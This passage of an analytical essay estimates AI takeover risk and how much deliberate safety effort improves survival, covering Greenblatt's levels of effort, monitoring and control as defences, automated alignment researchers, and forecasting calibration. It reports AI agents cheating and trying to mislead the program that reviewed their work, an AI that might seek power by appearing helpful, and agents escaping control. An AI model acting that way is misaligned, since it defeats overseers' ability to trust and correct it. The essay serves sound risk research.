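The remaining objection is that attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could destroy humanity even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky replied that people who want to cause mass destruction occasionally appear, but they haven't managed anything on this scale. One reader suggested that a single misaligned AI could launch a self-copying space probe, which would be very hard to track down. Another answered that a missile could catch the probe, because the probe has to slow down before it lands and the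 missile doesn't. It seems more important that, as a third point in the exchange held, monitoring would already have failed if an AI could build and launch such a probe unnoticed.

Even if each objection is less than 50% likely to be right, it may be very likely that at least one is. Suppose each of the three has a 40% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none is right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If they are always right or wrong together, it is 60%. It could even be zero, since the three chances add up to more than 100% and could cover every possible case.

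Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding takeover if none of the objections is right, and a 5% chance if at least one is.

| How the objections are related (invented figures) | Chance that none is right | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is always right | 0% | 5% |
| Independent | 21.6% | 19% |
| All right or all wrong together | 60% | 44% |

Some positive relation seems likely, because very fast progress would also give a misaligned system a bigger advantage over its opponents. Karnofsky's claim of more than 10% therefore passes this test by a fair margin. His later figure of roughly 50% does not follow from "less than 50% each". If the objections are independent and the assumptions about survival stay the same, that figure requires each objection to be no more than about 12% likely.

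### Luck that has to recur

If the danger continues after humanity gets through the arrival of powerful AI, one lucky break won't be enough. A 1% risk of catastrophe per decade leaves a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The table compares this with two cases in which the risk falls.

| Risk of catastrophe (invented figures) | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 1,000 years |
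|---|---|---|
| 1% per decade throughout | 90% | 37% |
| 1% per decade at first, halving every century | 90% | 82% |
| 1% per decade for a century, then none | 90% | 90% |

All three cases are identical for the first hundred years, so people who survived that long could not infer from their survival which case they were in. They would need an independent reason to think the risk was falling.

Even luck about settled facts may have to recur. If every possible AI system is easy to align, humanity needs that luck only once, but as Martin pointed out, the methods that are enough for one generation of models may fail on the next. If each of ten generations has a 90% chance of being easy to align, the chance that all ten are is 90% if one underlying fact decides them all, and 35% if they are independent. A careful developer's lead is even less durable, since a competitor can overtake it at any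 time.

Cappelen and colleagues give an example of good luck that would not last. In it, people build very intelligent AI systems that have no interest in humanity and immediately leave the Earth without harming anyone. The companies that made them would have lost their product, so they would try to build systems that stay and do as they are told. Since nobody was hurt, nobody would have learned to stop, and humanity would need to be lucky again with the next systems.

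They also describe how humanity might come to need less luck. Over several centuries, people might settle many planets, including one that suits humans but makes AI systems break down. With more planets settled, people and AI would also have less reason to compete for resources. This would help only if humanity survived long enough to leave Earth.

Karnofsky's argument requires only enough luck to reach a period in which AI of roughly human ability does useful work, but that work must then produce a lasting solution. The solution can't just be more AI with the motives of an ordinary person, because Karnofsky's comparison with people who would like to rule the world but don't try works only while AI is too weak to succeed. In the discussion of his post, one commenter pointed to autocrats as evidence of what humans do with unchecked power. A few, as in Singapore, have governed tolerably, but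 most have not, and they tend to get worse the longer they rule. This evidence is less clear because ruthless people may be more likely to become autocrats.

The period of useful work might also give no warning of what comes next. Karnofsky says that an AI seeking power might do best to only help while people put it in charge of more and more. If people mistook its helpfulness for alignment, they would have no reason to look for a lasting solution.

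Suppose luck gives humanity a 50% chance of getting through the arrival of powerful AI. If a risk of 1% per decade remains after that, the chance of surviving the next thousand years is about 18%. Removing the remaining risk entirely would raise that chance to 50%, so 32 percentage points depend on what people do after powerful AI arrives.

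## What effort adds and which worlds to plan for

To measure what deliberate effort adds, we have to imagine the same world with and without it. There are four possible results.

| | Humanity would survive without effort | Humanity would not survive without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives with effort | Safe anyway | Saved by effort |
| Humanity does not survive with effort | Lost because of effort | Lost anyway |

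Effort's contribution to the chance of survival is the probability of "saved by effort" minus the probability of "lost because of effort". People see only one version of their world, either with the effort or without it, so even survivors couldn't be sure that effort had saved them.

Cotton-Barratt points out that if one group doesn't do a piece of research, somebody else usually does it later, so extra research mostly brings the solution forward. For many problems, this means a few more years of benefit. With AI, it could determine whether the solution arrives before the first dangerous system. To use invented figures, suppose extra researchers would bring a solution forward by six months, and there is a 3% chance that it would otherwise arrive in the six months after the first dangerous system. Their work then adds 3 percentage points to the chance of survival. A six-month pause in AI development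 would add the same 3 points by delaying the dangerous system instead.

### Easy, middling and hard worlds

The table below gives invented figures for three kinds of world, which differ in how hard it is to avoid catastrophe. "Well-played" effort means people do the useful work competently and in time.

| World (invented figures) | Credence | Survival with little effort | Survival with well-played effort | Points added to the total |
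|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 90% | 97% | 1.75 |
| Middling | 45% | 20% | 60% | 18 |
| Hard | 30% | 2% | 10% | 2.4 |
| All worlds | 100% | 32% | 54% | 22 |

With little effort, the chance of survival is 0.25 × 90% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 32%. A well-executed effort raises it to about 54%. If that effort never causes a catastrophe, humanity survives with or without it in 32% of cases, survives only because of it in 22%, and is lost either way in 46%. So in 59% of the cases where humanity survives, it would have survived without the effort, even though the effort raised the chance of survival by more than two thirds.

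About 81% of the gain comes from the middling worlds. That share depends on the credence given to each kind of world as well as on how much effort can help there. A pessimist who gives middling worlds 15% and hard worlds 60%, but agrees with everything else in the table, would expect a gain of only 12.6 points, with just under half from middling worlds and 38% from hard ones.

Effort can also do harm. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. He says many people concerned about AI risk assume such projects do more harm than good. A careful company still adds a competitor to the race, and its discoveries can help less careful companies. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes a plan for an imaginary developer,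 Magma, whose only objective is to minimise the risk of takeover by AI or by people. It warns that the plan is dangerous because Magma would take dangerous actions if that objective required them.

We can't work out how much harm effort does from the totals of 32% and 54%, because harm and benefit can cancel out. Suppose that 3% of all worlds would have survived without effort but are destroyed because of it. Effort must then save about 25% of worlds to produce the same totals, and the share of survivors who would have survived anyway falls from 59% to 54%. At the extreme, the figures in the table are compatible with effort saving 32.5% of worlds and destroying about 10%, which would lower that share to 40%. Estimating how much humanity owes to luck therefore requires a separate estimate of the harm.

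### Greenblatt's five levels of effort

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the source of the 75% estimate for takeover risk with almost no dedicated effort, also covers four higher levels of effort. Greenblatt defines each level by how much governments and companies are willing to do, and estimates how likely that level is and how likely a takeover would then be.

| Level | What people do | Chance of this level | Risk of takeover |
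|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A strong international agreement slows AI down, for perhaps ten years, and pays for a huge amount of safety work | 5% | 7% |
| Plan B | The US government makes it a priority to protect American companies' lead, which gives them one to three years for safety | 10% | 13% |
| Plan C | The leading company is two to nine months ahead and spends much of that time on safety | 25% | 20% |
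| Plan D | The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously, but 10 to 30 of its staff do and get about 3% of its computing power | 45% | 45% |
| Plan E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

Weighting the risk at each level by the chance of that level gives a total risk of about 38%, or a 62% chance of avoiding takeover. If the risk without effort would be 75% in all of these worlds, 25 of those 62 percentage points don't depend on effort. Effort therefore accounts for about 60% of the chance of avoiding takeover by Greenblatt's figures, compared with about 40% by Christiano's answer about human-built AI.

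The biggest opportunity in these figures is to persuade a careless leading company to become a careful one. Moving every Plan D world to Plan C would lower the total risk by 45% × 25, or about 11 points. Moving every Plan E world to Plan D would lower it by 4.5 points, and moving every Plan C world to Plan B by less than 2. An international agreement would help a Plan D world most, lowering the risk there by 38 points, but it is much less likely to happen. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more in late 2026 is close to the shortest delay that would count as Plan C.

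These differences may not measure the effect of effort alone. Governments are more likely to sign a strong agreement if AI has already proved dangerous, so Plan A worlds may be harder than average. In that case, the table understates how much the agreement helps. On the other hand, a country that cooperates on AI may be better governed in other ways that also reduce the risk, in which case the table overstates how much the agreement helps.

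### What well-played research involves

*Addressing Misalignment* outlines Google DeepMind's approach, which has two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge its behaviour. The second is to monitor the model and restrict what it can access, in case the training has failed. Monitoring and restrictions are most valuable in worlds where training often goes wrong but people can still contain the resulting model.

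Anthropic has described how developers could respond to such failures. They would audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel, including examination of its internal workings. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as clearly as they could why alignment didn't seem to be working.

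Trying again is also risky. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model and the audits miss 10% of misaligned models (invented figures). Within ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that one passes. In a hard world, persistence could therefore make even a good audit falsely reassuring, and the most useful step may be to stop and explain why. Few alignment methods work in such a world, so much of the rise from 2% to 10% in the hard row of the table would probably have to come from explanations that persuaded governments to halt development.

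### Automated alignment researchers

Some of this work no longer needs many human researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed people on the open research problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described a broader test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

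Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several public tests without showing the agent the questions. The agents posted their results on a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method. The main measure was how much a method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score.

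The agents found methods that closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. Comparing averages exaggerates the difference, because the best human proposal was much closer.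 Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than that proposal.

The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and refine what the agents find. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

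The improvements may have reduced the models' other abilities. Anthropic says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen and colleagues report that the trained models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These losses passed the capability check because it had too few questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss that customers would notice.

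A smaller experiment came closer to what developers hope for, which is a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve Opus 4.8's score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through much more reinforcement learning, which is where Hubinger expects the most serious problems.

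Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent just retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 produced the method they reported for any fault. They found the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic has separately found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. That is a concern here because sharing results seemed to help the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results in one run, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23% to 17%.

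This is good evidence that AI can speed up work on faults people can already measure. That should make well-played effort easier, and so more likely, in the easy worlds and many of the middling ones in the table of three worlds. It should help much less in hard worlds, where there may be no test for the dangerous fault. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Experiments on those faults would take much longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

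### Measuring effort in log-odds

The same work can add very different amounts to the chance of survival, depending on how good that chance already is. Log-odds make this easier to see. If the chance of survival is *p*, then:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Adding one unit multiplies the odds of survival by about 2.7.

| Chance of survival before | After adding one unit of log-odds | Gain in points |
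|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

In the table of three worlds, well-executed effort adds about 1.3 units in easy worlds, 1.8 in middling ones and 1.7 in hard ones. By this measure, effort accomplishes almost as much in a hard world as in a middling one. But it raises the chance of survival by only 8 percentage points in a hard world, compared with 40 in a middling one, because that chance starts at 2% instead of 20%.

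Yudkowsky made this measure well known in a post on 1 April 2022 that announced "Death with Dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The title was a joke, but most of the argument was serious. He thought humanity's chances were so poor that doubling them would only move them "from 0% to 0%", which is not very motivating. He suggested that people instead try to earn "dignity", measured by how much they improved humanity's log-odds of survival.

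Christiano disagreed with most of the post's claims about the world but liked the measure, because people with very different views can agree about how much a piece of work helps. Suppose a great research success lowers his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%. Yudkowsky might say the same success lowered it from 99% to 98%. The odds of survival roughly double in both cases, so the two would disagree only about how much is left to do. In the same discussion, a commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Finding one digit makes a random guess ten times as likely to succeed, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

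In one simple model, research always adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research passes some threshold *t*, and that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with average *m* and spread *s*. The log-odds of success are then (*m* − *t*)/*s*, so raising the average by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log-odds, however high the threshold is.

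*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) considers a related case, in which extinction happens only if several defences all fail. If the chance of extinction is small, its log-odds are close to the sum of the logarithms of the defences' chances of failing, so halving any one of them lowers the log-odds of extinction by about the same amount. For the alignment fan in the earlier table of four paths, halving oversight's chance of failing from 60% to 30% would halve the risk of catastrophe, as would halving alignment's from 50% to 25%. The post's conclusion is only that log-odds might help in comparing defences, not that people should try to minimise them.

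Using log-odds of survival as the goal can lead to bad decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to give a 0.1% or 1% chance. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance on average, so it is better for humanity, but its average log-odds are lower. Yudkowsky replied that the final goal is still to raise the probability of survival. He thinks improving log-odds is a good short-term guide when the chances are low and people expect more opportunities to improve them, just as a gambler with many bets ahead tries to increase their money by a percentage each time instead of risking it all at once.

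To choose between projects, we therefore have to convert log-odds back into probability. If we started from little effort and could add one unit of log-odds in only one of the three kinds of world, the total chance of survival would rise by 9.2 percentage points for middling worlds, 1.5 for easy ones and 1.0 for hard ones.

### A portfolio across difficulties

The value of extra work on middling worlds falls as more people do it, so it doesn't follow that everyone should work on them. Olah describes safety research as "eating marginal probability" because each advance makes humanity safe in slightly harder scenarios. The value of each advance depends on how likely those scenarios are and how many people are already working on them. Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2023 to justify a portfolio of research. Its work would help to prevent misuse in an optimistic scenario, find safer ways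 to train AI in an intermediate one, and gather evidence for raising the alarm in a pessimistic one.

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the value of a little extra work is *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of a solution, *z* is the amount of work already done, and *k* measures how tractable the problem is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first team to work on middling worlds would raise the total chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points, the first on hard worlds by 1.2, and the first on easy worlds by 1. Roughly following the formula, let the second team on each add half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first three teams should all work on middling worlds, where they add 4.5, 2.25 and 1.5 points. A fourth team there would add only 1.1, so it should work on hard worlds. The fifth should go back to middling worlds, and the sixth should work on easy ones.

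Differences in tractability matter most when a problem is probably impossible or clearly can't be solved soon. Hard worlds may well include such problems. If they do, another alignment team would add almost nothing in those worlds, though a team working on a treaty might still help.

A portfolio makes sense only for humanity as a whole or for a large organisation. One person with a talent for mathematics might reasonably spend a whole career on the hard worlds, even if they think middling ones are more likely.

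### Planning for the worlds where effort matters

That researcher plans for a world without believing they are probably in it. People who work only on middling worlds can still give hard worlds a 30% probability. Ignoring hard worlds when choosing between projects does no harm if none of the projects would make a difference there.

Ignoring some worlds stops being harmless if a project could do damage in them. Suppose that a drastic attempt to delay AI would raise survival in middling worlds from 20% to 30%, but would also start a conflict that lowered it in easy worlds from 90% to 70% (invented figures). Weighted by how likely each kind of world is, the project adds 4.5 points to overall survival through middling worlds and subtracts 5 through easy ones, so it makes catastrophe more likely. A planner who acted as if the world were middling would count only the gain.

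Yudkowsky's 2022 post warned against this way of planning. He noticed that when people meet a discouraging fact, they tend to say that humanity is doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume that it isn't. They then do the same with the next fact, usually without keeping count. Four independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, all hold in only about 6% of possible worlds. A plan that raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points in those worlds and does nothing elsewhere adds 2.5 points overall, which is less than a dull project that adds 3 points everywhere.

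He thinks a person can sensibly stake everything on an unlikely assumption only once, if ever. He also expects most such plans to fail even when their assumptions hold, because surprises in an unfamiliar field usually make things harder. Some would do harm, since their inventors can answer every objection by saying that everyone will die otherwise. In his view, if humanity survives, it will be because people kept facing their real situation and were ready to use unexpected good news when it came.

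Jeffrey Ladish agreed with much of this but disliked the slogan, which made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a different slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the few cards that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come up. Ladish denied that this means assuming whatever is convenient, and distinguished comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction.

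Suppose humanity can survive only if somebody solves alignment and a treaty also holds, and the treaty has a 30% chance of holding (an invented figure). An alignment researcher can safely plan as if the treaty will hold, because no alignment project would save anyone if it didn't. The treaty's low chance reduces the value of every alignment project by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one is best. But the researcher can't safely assume that their favourite alignment method will work, because that ignores the worlds where it fails and switching to another method would have helped.

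It is hard to know which conditions are really necessary. Commenters objected that Magic players can often work out their outs, but nobody knows all of humanity's. People who think they have found the only way to survive may ruin other ways they never noticed. A hundred people playing to different outs might also work against each other. And it is easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people who drew the wrong lesson could do great harm. Ladish accepted that this was a legitimate concern, but said that people attracted to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He was more worried that constant pessimism would discourage people from looking for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's pessimism had made it harder to stay motivated.

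Karnofsky avoids some of this trouble by preferring a "playbook" to a plan. A plan suggests that humanity will fail unless several specific things go right. He thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding catastrophe even with little effort, so any measure that helps is worth taking even if others fail. That advice suits someone who shares his view of luck, but on Yudkowsky's view, many measures that look helpful would make no difference.

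Another approach is to prepare for several scenarios and favour measures that rely on the fewest assumptions. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that works through four scenarios and lists what each would need to end well. Barnett and Scher prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. According to the post, this scenario depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways.

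But how likely the conditions are to hold together matters more than how many there are. If four independent conditions each have a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is 66%. Greenblatt puts the chance of enough political will for a strong international agreement at 5%, so if the halt requires such an agreement, that one condition is a greater obstacle than the other four combined. Preparing for a halt could still be worthwhile if it made the agreement more likely, or if the same preparations helped governments respond to a smaller emergency.

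## Why these estimates are hard to calibrate

The probabilities in the earlier sections are all somebody's judgement, and people normally test such judgements by comparing them with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill, because somebody who knows it rains on 30% of days could forecast 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated. Forecasting competitions therefore use scoring rules that also reward confidence when it is right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

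Humanity's survival is a single event. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 95% chance, another gives it 50%, and humanity survives. This outcome favors the first forecast by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. If we had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right, we should now be about 66% confident in the first. Their Brier scores, 0.0025 and 0.25 (lower is better), make the gap look much larger. But half the time, someone who gives a fair coin a 95% chance of landing heads will also score better on a single toss than someone who says 50%.

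A catastrophe would favour, by 10 to 1, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance over an optimist who gave it 5%, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts. Seeing five similar civilisations all survive would favour the optimist by about 25 to 1, but we can observe only our own.

Learning why humanity survived could be more informative than learning only that it did. Anna and Ben from the first section both gave survival 80%, so survival alone wouldn't favour either of them. But Anna thought that if humanity survived, there was a 75% chance that safety had taken little effort, and Ben gave this 10%. If safety did turn out to have taken little effort, the evidence would favour Anna by 7.5 to 1. However, survivors may not be able to tell why they survived, especially if two paths would each have been enough.

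### Track records and rare events

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives two reasons not to trust forecasters on AI risk just because they have done best on other questions. One is that their skill may not carry over. If somebody with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them.

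The other reason is that exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G is therefore wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. To be 95% sure that F would outscore G, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

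These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores much more than the difference between the forecasters does. If they forecast the same events, a similar calculation for the logarithmic score gives roughly 100,000. If we also restrict the test to events that F puts below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to events with a real chance of one in a million, seeing 300 of them fail to happen would favour the lower figure by about 20 to 1. People could therefore detect this exaggeration by collecting enough rare events, but they would still have to assume that a forecaster who is good at predicting those events is also good at predicting AI catastrophe. The problem also matters much more for a dispute between 1% and one in a million than for one between 20% and 60%.

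Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the average of the probabilities they consider plausible than the median. In an invented example, a forecaster is 90% confident that a risk is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the median. The average is the right figure to use, as with Bates's simulated forecasts, so the higher estimate isn't a bias.

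### Can survivors learn from having survived?

The ratio of 1.9 to 1 assumes that people can treat their own survival as evidence. This is debatable, because nobody could observe that they had not survived.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history look safer than it was. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as an enormous volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. The probability that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is:

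*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Imagine 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption, *P*, is 50% and the chance that people survive one, *Q*, is 10%. Eruptions happen on 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, of which 50, or about 9%, have had an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that nobody survives. They call the region of history that no observer could see the "anthropic shadow". Their examples are mostly natural hazards that scientists estimate from records on Earth, such as asteroid craters. If the argument also applied to AI, we could learn nothing about how dangerous AI was from decades without a catastrophe.

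Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors will have seen unusually few eruptions for any given level of danger, but survival is also more likely if eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They compare a "violent" hypothesis, which gives each period a 50% chance of an eruption, with a "quiet" one, which gives each period a 1 in 11 chance. As before, only a tenth of eruptions are survivable.

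| Evidence (invented figures) | Hypothesis it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | Quiet | 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | Violent | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | Quiet | 72 to 1 |

The total of 72 to 1 is the same as we would get from a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, where nobody's life depended on the result. The record would seem misleading only to someone who looked at the middle row alone.

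Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's volcanoes from a safe distance. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so nobody would object if she treated its survival as evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history and facts about volcanoes. They differ only in knowing which of the two they are, and that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack can learn from the record if Jill can.

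Thomas assumes that we should match our credences to known chances, such as 50% for a fair coin, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. This premise is disputable because it conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a conclusion similar to Thomas's with a different argument. It argues that the effect appears only if we make a very specific choice about which observers to count ourselves among, and disappears under a method of reasoning that hardly depends on that choice.

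The critics' case is stronger, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could easily have had different evidence. So survival does count as evidence, though it may count for very little. Optimists and pessimists both expected humanity to survive the AI systems of 2023, which were too weak to destroy it, so surviving them favours neither side.

Near misses also need careful interpretation. To use invented figures, suppose AI agents escape control ten times without causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe all ten times would be only 2.8% if each escape had a 30% chance of causing one, but 90% if each had a 1% chance. The record would therefore favour the 1% estimate over the 30% estimate by about 32 to 1. But this applies only to escapes by systems strong enough to cause a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how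 often control fails than of what will happen when it fails with a much stronger system.

Selection distorts forecasters' reputations. Suppose the forecaster who gave survival a 50% chance was right. In half of the possible futures there may be nobody left to say so, and in the other half people remember the forecast as a false alarm. The optimist looks better in every future where people are around to compare the two, even though survival is only 1.9 times as likely under the optimist's forecast.

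### What splitting a category does to its total

People tend to judge an outcome more likely when they consider the ways it could happen one by one. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was due to cancer at 18%, to a heart attack at 22%, and to some other natural cause at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants, asked about natural causes as a whole, said 58%.

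Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains results like this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Dividing an outcome into its parts raises its judged probability, and dividing the alternative lowers it. These effects are weaker when people estimate frequencies. When people consider only two possibilities, such as survival and catastrophe, their answers add up to 100%.

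*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) cites an earlier finding that listing the ways a patient might survive makes survival seem more likely. A forecaster who lists ways for humanity to survive could overestimate the chance of survival for the same reason.

In the experiment on causes of death, the estimates for the parts added up to about 1.26 times the estimate for the whole. If four survival paths each deserve a 30% chance when the earlier ones fail, the risk of catastrophe is 24%. If the forecaster inflates each chance by the same factor, to about 38%, the risk falls to 15%. The factor is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how large the effect is for questions about AI. But a longer list contains more chances that could be inflated, which is one more reason to take seriously Yudkowsky's joke about dividing okay outcomes into enough categories.

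People who read such a list may make the opposite mistake. Karmarkar and Kupor told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that could spread it, and another saw the same list with a probability for each kind, such as 8%. Karmarkar and Kupor expected the bare list to make infection seem more likely and the small probabilities to make it seem less likely. Across their experiments, people gave lower estimates of the total after seeing small probabilities for its parts, even when they also saw the correct total. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people do something closer to averaging the parts than adding them. A table that gives each path to survival a small probability might therefore leave readers too pessimistic, even though writing it may have made its author too optimistic.

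Dividing catastrophe in as much detail as survival should reduce the problem, since the detail then raises both estimates by a similar amount. It also helps to ask people for the total probability before showing them the parts, and to ask in how many of 100 possible futures each outcome happens.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the best sources of evidence on how groups make these estimates. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

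Narayanan and Kapoor report the results for human extinction caused by AI before 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others. Humanity surviving to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either, because it would favour the median superforecaster's estimate over the median expert's by only about 1.03 to 1.

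The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth as they work harder. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if there is little evidence to find, people may score better by staying near a published median. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

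Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. The largest surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
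| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depend on how fast language models were improving, so the true figure is much lower. Even so, just one of these results distinguishes the two groups better than humanity's survival to 2100 would.

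The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, well above the median forecasts of $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The forecasters also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A forecaster who assumed that technology always beats expectations would have done badly on these questions.

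Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

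### Does accuracy on near questions carry over?

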